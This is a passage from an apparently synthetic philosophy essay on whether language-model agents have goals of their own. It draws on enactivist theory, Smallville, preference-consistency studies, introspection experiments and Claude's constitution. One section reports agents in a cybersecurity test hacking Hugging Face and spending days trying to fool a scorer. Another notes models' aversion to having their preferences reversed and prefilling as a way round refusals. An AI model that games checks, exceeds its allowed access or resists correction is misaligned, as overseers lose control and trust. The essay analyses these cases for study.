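The CoinRun agent couldn't assess its goals, but a system built on a large language model can at least write an assessment of them. If someone asks such a system why it is doing something, it will usually give a reason, and it may describe the goal as its own. That description is weak evidence by itself, because the model learned from a lot of text in which people talk about their goals. Better evidence comes from how these systems work and what happens when researchers interfere with them.

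### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is to follow a piece of text. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) illustrate its training with the example "Elephants don't play". Before training, the model might give "purple" the highest probability as the next word. The training program compares this with the correct word, "chess", and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. It repeats this over a vast collection of text. Developers then train the model further on particular tasks and on people's ratings of its answers.

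The finished model writes an answer by choosing a word, adding it to the text, and processing the longer text to choose the next one. Its weights don't change during use, so Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

Engineers turn a model into an agent by running it inside an ordinary program that keeps such notes and carries out commands. Suppose a hospital uses one to keep its wards stocked with dressings. The prompt contains the task, a weekly budget, and descriptions of the tools the agent can use, such as the stock database and the ordering system. The agent then works in a loop:

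1. The program gives the model the prompt and a transcript of everything so far.
2. The model writes some text, which may include a plan or a command such as "check stock, ward 6".
3. The program carries out the command and adds the result to the transcript.
4. The program goes back to the first step, unless the model has written that the job is finished.

The program can also save some of the model's notes and add the relevant ones to later prompts, so the agent has a memory that lasts beyond a single run. Other common additions include asking the model to criticise its own plans and letting several agents exchange messages.

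Such an agent has three candidate kinds of goal:

| Candidate goal | Example | Where it is stored | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task in the prompt | Keep the wards stocked | The prompt | Until someone changes the prompt |
| A disposition from training | Avoid lying to suppliers | The weights | Until someone retrains the model |
| A subgoal formed during a run | Find a cheaper supplier | The transcript or saved notes | Until the agent drops it or loses the text |

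The task is much like an order to the delivery robot, and the disposition is like a motive that somebody installed by training. The subgoal is the best candidate for a goal of the agent's own, because it may depend on prices and shortages that nobody at the hospital knew about.

### The weights, the running instance and the character

It is unclear which entity would own these goals. Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard to say what the system is. It could be the text the model is processing, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is running.

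The weights are a poor candidate for the owner of most of the agent's goals. They are a file that does nothing until a computer runs it. A hospital and a law firm could use the same weights at the same time, but only the hospital's agent would be looking for a cheaper supplier of dressings. The weights store the dispositions from training, but not the task or the subgoal.

A running instance, meaning the weights processing one transcript, has all three kinds of goal and can succeed or fail at them. An engineer could easily copy the transcript halfway through a run and let both copies continue, and each would then be looking for a cheaper supplier. This is strange but doesn't rule out ownership. If a person somehow divided in two, both resulting people would presumably want what she had wanted. The short life of most instances is a bigger problem, because an instance that ends after ten minutes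 has little time to build anything that depends on its goals.

The third candidate is the character that the model presents. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic trains its Claude models to produce the words of an Assistant character in a dialogue with a user. The same weights can also produce a villain's lines in a story, and few people would conclude that the model had acquired the villain's goals. The Assistant appears across runs with much the same manner and scruples, so it is natural to attribute the dispositions from training to that character.

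However, a character can have goals even if no one exists who has them. Harriet Smith wants Emma's approval, but only in the novel *Emma*. Unlike Harriet's goals, the Assistant's supposed goals affect which orders a real hospital places, but a running instance places those orders. The instance therefore seems the best candidate for the owner of the task and the subgoals. The weights and the character explain why different instances behave alike, as breeding explains why different collies herd.

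### The enactive case against language models

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models aren't autonomous agents. They apply the three conditions from "Defining Agency", which require a system to define itself as an individual, act by its own norms, and be the source of its interaction with the environment.

They think language models clearly fail the individuality condition. People build and maintain the model, and its own activity neither produces it nor directly affects it. Swimming helps a bacterium get the energy it needs to maintain its membrane, whereas answering questions doesn't change a model's weights.

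They think models fail the normativity condition too, because nothing a model does puts it at risk of breaking down. Its standard of success is a loss function, a formula that people chose to measure its errors during training. As evidence that the model has no standard of its own, they point out that it can often find mistakes in an answer if someone asks, but doesn't notice them otherwise. They call its output "purpose-structured" because the model learned from text that people wrote for a purpose, but they deny that the output is purposeful.

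The evidence from unnoticed mistakes is weaker than the rest of the argument. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves report that developers now build planning and self-evaluation into "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Such a model may correct an error without a new request. They could reply that it learned to do so because people rewarded it, so the standard still came from outside. But the argument would then be about where norms come from, and it would count against the bacterium too. The trained model also doesn't use the loss function to choose what to do, just as the trained CoinRun agent doesn't use the reward.

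Language models only partly meet the condition of interactional asymmetry. A model with no memory responds to a prompt rather as a ball rolls down a slope, but each word it writes becomes part of the text that determines the next, so it partly changes what it is responding to. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that the additions that turn a model into a language-model agent make it more of a source of its own interactions, but they conclude that it still falls short of agency. They describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks".

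### What memory changes

The argument that language-model agents merely react is strongest for a chatbot that begins each conversation afresh. It is much weaker for an agent that manages a hospital's stock for a year, because that agent starts many of its interactions. It keeps notes on suppliers and seasonal demand, and it schedules its own next check without waiting for a person to prompt it.

Memory also affects individuality. The agent's own activity produces its notes, which shape what it does next. The notes may also support one another. A weekly check keeps the price list accurate, the price list makes the ordering plan worth following, and the plan includes the weekly check. The cellist's habits kept one another going in a similar way. Barandiaran and Almendros allow that a self-sustaining network of habits can ground agency above the level of metabolism, so they can't dismiss the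 comparison just because the agent has no living body.

The agent's way of working runs down without activity, even though its memory doesn't decay. If the hospital switches the agent off for six months, the files will be intact when it comes back, so someone could object that the notes aren't precarious. But the prices in them will be out of date, two suppliers may have closed, and the ordering plan may no longer work.

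Nothing suggests that this matters to the agent as well as to the hospital. The agent updates its prices because accurate prices help to keep the wards stocked. If the hospital changed the task to booking taxis, the agent would let its network of notes lapse without resistance, whereas the cellist would be unlikely to give up her quartet just because someone told her to do something else. A long memory therefore largely meets the asymmetry condition and partly meets the individuality condition, but it does little to meet the normativity condition as long as the task in the prompt governs everything else.

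### New purposes formed along the way

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, propose a criterion that doesn't require an agent to be alive or conscious. Every autonomous system, they argue, begins with goals that a designer or nature gave it. An agent can also develop new goals while pursuing the given ones. A capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone may start trying to crack open other things. Some octopuses have learned to hunt with certain fish, and an octopus that has learned this may set out to find fish before it hunts.

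An agent's behaviour must also depend on three factors that its own actions change in turn: its accessible history (what it has learned and achieved), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can interact with its surroundings) and its environment. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil call the resulting behaviour authentic because it reflects the individual's own experiences and not just the characteristics of its type.

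By this criterion, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil deny that single-celled organisms are authentic, since the organisms' reactions seem to depend entirely on the dispositions of their kind. A bacterium is therefore not an agent on their theory, although it is the enactive theory's standard example of one. A future language-model agent might qualify on their theory but not on the enactive one.

They didn't think the language models of 2024 qualified, but they found the necessary parts in two existing systems. One was Coscientist, which connected GPT-4 to a web search, a document reader, a program for running code and chemistry laboratory equipment. It could plan and carry out a chemical reaction from a single request. It had a repertoire, but a fixed one, and it kept no history from one experiment to the next.

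The other was a simulated town called Smallville, which Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. A language model controlled each resident. Each resident started with a paragraph describing its job, relationships and character, and the program recorded everything the resident did and encountered. Before each action, the program retrieved the relevant memories. The model periodically summarised memories into a reflection, for example that the resident liked music. When one resident was prompted to organise a Valentine's party, it invited nine others, and three of them passed the invitation on. Residents that accepted changed their plans for the day.

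Park and colleagues compared the residents of Smallville, their simulated town, to animated characters and denied that the residents had genuine agency. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think there is a case for calling the residents genuine agents inside the simulation. They suggest that a system with Smallville's memory and tools like Coscientist's could be an agent in the real world, especially if it could learn to use new tools or write its own.

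The proposal explains how a goal can come from an individual agent's history rather than its type. It is less successful as an account of ownership, because the new purposes could all be means to the given ones, as the cheetah's goal of getting close to its prey was a means to eating. The octopus looks for fish to catch prey, and a resident goes to the party because its starting description made it sociable.

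Smallville also shows why a history of one's own isn't enough to make a goal one's own. People could act as a resident's "inner voice" by changing the instructions in its prompt. Suppose someone used this to tell the pharmacist that he had always wanted to leave his family and become a sailor. The program would record his inquiries at the harbour, he would reflect that he loved the sea, and his later plans would build on both. Everything after the intervention would come from his individual history, but the goal would be as foreign to his earlier life as philosophy was to Beth's. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that authentic actions mustn't result from manipulation, but this condition needs an account of manipulation, which their three factors don't supply.

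### An aim that nobody assigned

A real case raises the same question about new purposes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let outside investigators examine what the agents had done and written. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, describes agents that had found a way to cheat and then spent days trying to get the test's scoring program to accept it.

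Nobody had given the agents the goal of fooling the scorer. They persisted at it and tried different methods, which is better evidence that they were pursuing a goal than the CoinRun agent's run to the end of the level. By van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's criterion, fooling the scorer could well be a new purpose that the agents formed while pursuing one they had been given.

But an agent may adopt an unassigned aim only as a means to an assigned one. The agents had to pass a test, and fooling the scorer was a way to pass it. Just as the delivery robot's trip to the charger could be tested by cancelling its order, these agents could be tested by telling them that the scores no longer counted. If they stopped trying to fool the scorer, the aim was probably a means to the task as they had interpreted it. If they carried on, training may have left them with a more general disposition to beat scorers.

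Neither result would show that the aim was the agents' own. A disposition to beat scorers could be a side effect of training that nobody wanted, like the CoinRun agent's goal. To call it the agents' own, we would need evidence that other things they did depended on it, or that they would stand by it on reflection. The investigators' finding about the agents' aim doesn't establish either.

### Do models have consistent preferences?

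Standing by an aim requires a fairly stable standard for judging aims. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have one. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

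The researchers fitted a utility to each outcome, with a mean μ and a variance σ² to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability of preferring x to y is then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the closer its preferences are to a single consistent ranking.

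The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If a model chose at random between each pair, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. When they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

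The results also bear on the argument that a rational machine would protect its final goal, because larger models were more averse to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

The preferences may be less stable than the figures suggest. Combining the answers from both orders hides one kind of instability. A model that always picks the first option will choose x in half the trials and y in the other half, so the method will record it as indifferent, even though it has a firm preference in each trial that depends on the order. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more decisive across such variations, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The format also doesn't let a model answer that it has no preference. Finally, a language model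 can't keep a parrot, so a preference for receiving one may reflect what a person would probably choose.

Even a perfectly consistent ranking wouldn't show that the preferences were the model's own. A thermostat set to 20 degrees consistently "prefers" 19 to 18 and 18 to 17. Nor does inconsistency rule out ownership, since people often contradict themselves and their values are still theirs. Consistency is some evidence that the system has a standard that could be its own, because a system that answered at random would have no standard.

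The design also affects which entity could own the preferences. Mazeika and colleagues drew the answers from separate runs, so no single instance made all the choices in the ranking. The ranking describes a tendency in the weights, or perhaps the character, and the two may not agree. The researchers calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but they note that it may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly. A person whose choices and statements conflicted like this might be hiding a prejudice or might sincerely reject it. In the model's case, it isn't clear that the choices and the denial belong to the same subject.

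### Words that a model disowns

A model's denial that it intended an output is stronger evidence if it depends on what is going on inside the model. To test for this, Lindsey gave Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in the answer himself with a random word, such as "bread". He then asked whether they had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. The models usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

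A model could reach this answer in two ways. It might reread the conversation and work out that "bread" was an unlikely reply, as an outside reader could. Or it might check the word against its activations, the numbers the network calculated while processing the sentence, which would include a prediction of what it was about to write.

Lindsey distinguished these by changing the model's activations but not the text. He recorded a pattern of activity associated with bread and added it to the activations on the earlier sentence. The model then accepted the word as intentional more often and invented an explanation for why bread had come to mind. He repeated the experiment with 50 pairs of sentences and words. To control for the disturbance itself, he added the pattern for an unrelated word. Adding the right pattern only after the word had appeared didn't produce a similar effect. The effect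 was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and many of the other models showed it to some degree.

The experiment shows that a model's acceptance of a word can depend on whether an earlier internal state matched it. This is relevant to action ownership because Davidson also distinguished actions from accidents partly by what came before them. But the model's test is less demanding than his, since it seems to check only whether the state matched the word, not whether it produced the word. In the experiment, the state did not produce the word, because Lindsey typed it himself.

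The result is less informative about goal ownership. Lindsey supplied both the word and the state that made the model accept it, much as the dean's brainwashers supplied both Beth's new values and the outlook that led her to approve of them. Accepting something as one's own is evidence that it fits with the rest of one's present states, but doesn't show how those states arose. A word about bread is also very different from a goal that organises months of work.

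The ability is also unreliable. Lindsey calls failure the norm, and in a related experiment even the best models detected and named an added concept only about 20% of the time. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) tested ten other models on harmful answers that the researchers had started for them, a common way of getting round a model's refusals. None reliably recognised that this had happened, and on average the models claimed to have intended 25.3% of these answers. They also responded differently when asked about outside tampering instead of their own intentions.

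Models can also wrongly deny that their internal states have been altered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen-32B normally denied that anyone had added a concept to its activations, although its internal activity carried clear signs of detecting it. When they first gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with few extra false alarms. A model's statement that a goal is or isn't its own may therefore depend heavily on what it has just read.

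### Values that a model is trained to endorse

Anthropic hopes that Claude will regard some of the goals it gets from training as its own. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the company's intentions for the model's values and behaviour. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude uses the document's principles during training to criticise and revise its own answers, so the document is more than an instruction in the prompt. An earlier version had already affected the model's weights. According to *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026), a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values that was not in its prompt.

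Askell and colleagues think Claude's values can be its own even if they came from training. They point out that everyone's character comes from somewhere, and hope Claude's actions and attitudes can be a coherent, rational and endorsed expression of who it is. This is an endorsement account of ownership, close to Frankfurt's.

The method of giving reasons also resembles the view O'Shea found in Wolff, that a person makes an existing law her own by understanding why it has authority over her. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that models "need to understand why we want them to behave in certain ways". Several Claude models are among the listed authors.

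The training that produces a model's values also produces its endorsement of them. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat Claude's agreement as strong evidence that they got the values right. It is equally weak evidence that the values are Claude's own. If training would have led Claude to endorse almost any document, its endorsement of this one is little evidence that it has assessed the reasons.

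Training a model on a constitution differs from what the dean did to Beth, at least the first time. Beth already had values of her own to lose, but a model fresh from its first stage of training has no settled outlook and can continue a saint's speech or a swindler's. The way it gets its first character is more like Ernie's upbringing, or any child's. This answers the objection that training overrides values the model already had, but it doesn't show that the model's new values are its own.

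Anthropic also keeps control. *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a hierarchy in the document that puts the company first, then the businesses that use Claude, then individual users. This needn't prevent Claude's values from being its own, as the case of the trainee surgeon showed, but it does limit how Claude can act on a value it has endorsed.

A better test of the endorsement account would be whether the model could reject one of its values for a good reason, and do so across different conversations and wordings of the question. The experiments on introspection suggest that a single statement of agreement or disagreement would prove little. Askell and colleagues write that they want to know if Claude disagrees with them and that their decisions could change as a result. If a later model consistently objected to one of its values with good arguments, and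 its developers simply trained it until the objections stopped, they would be treating it much as the dean treated Beth.
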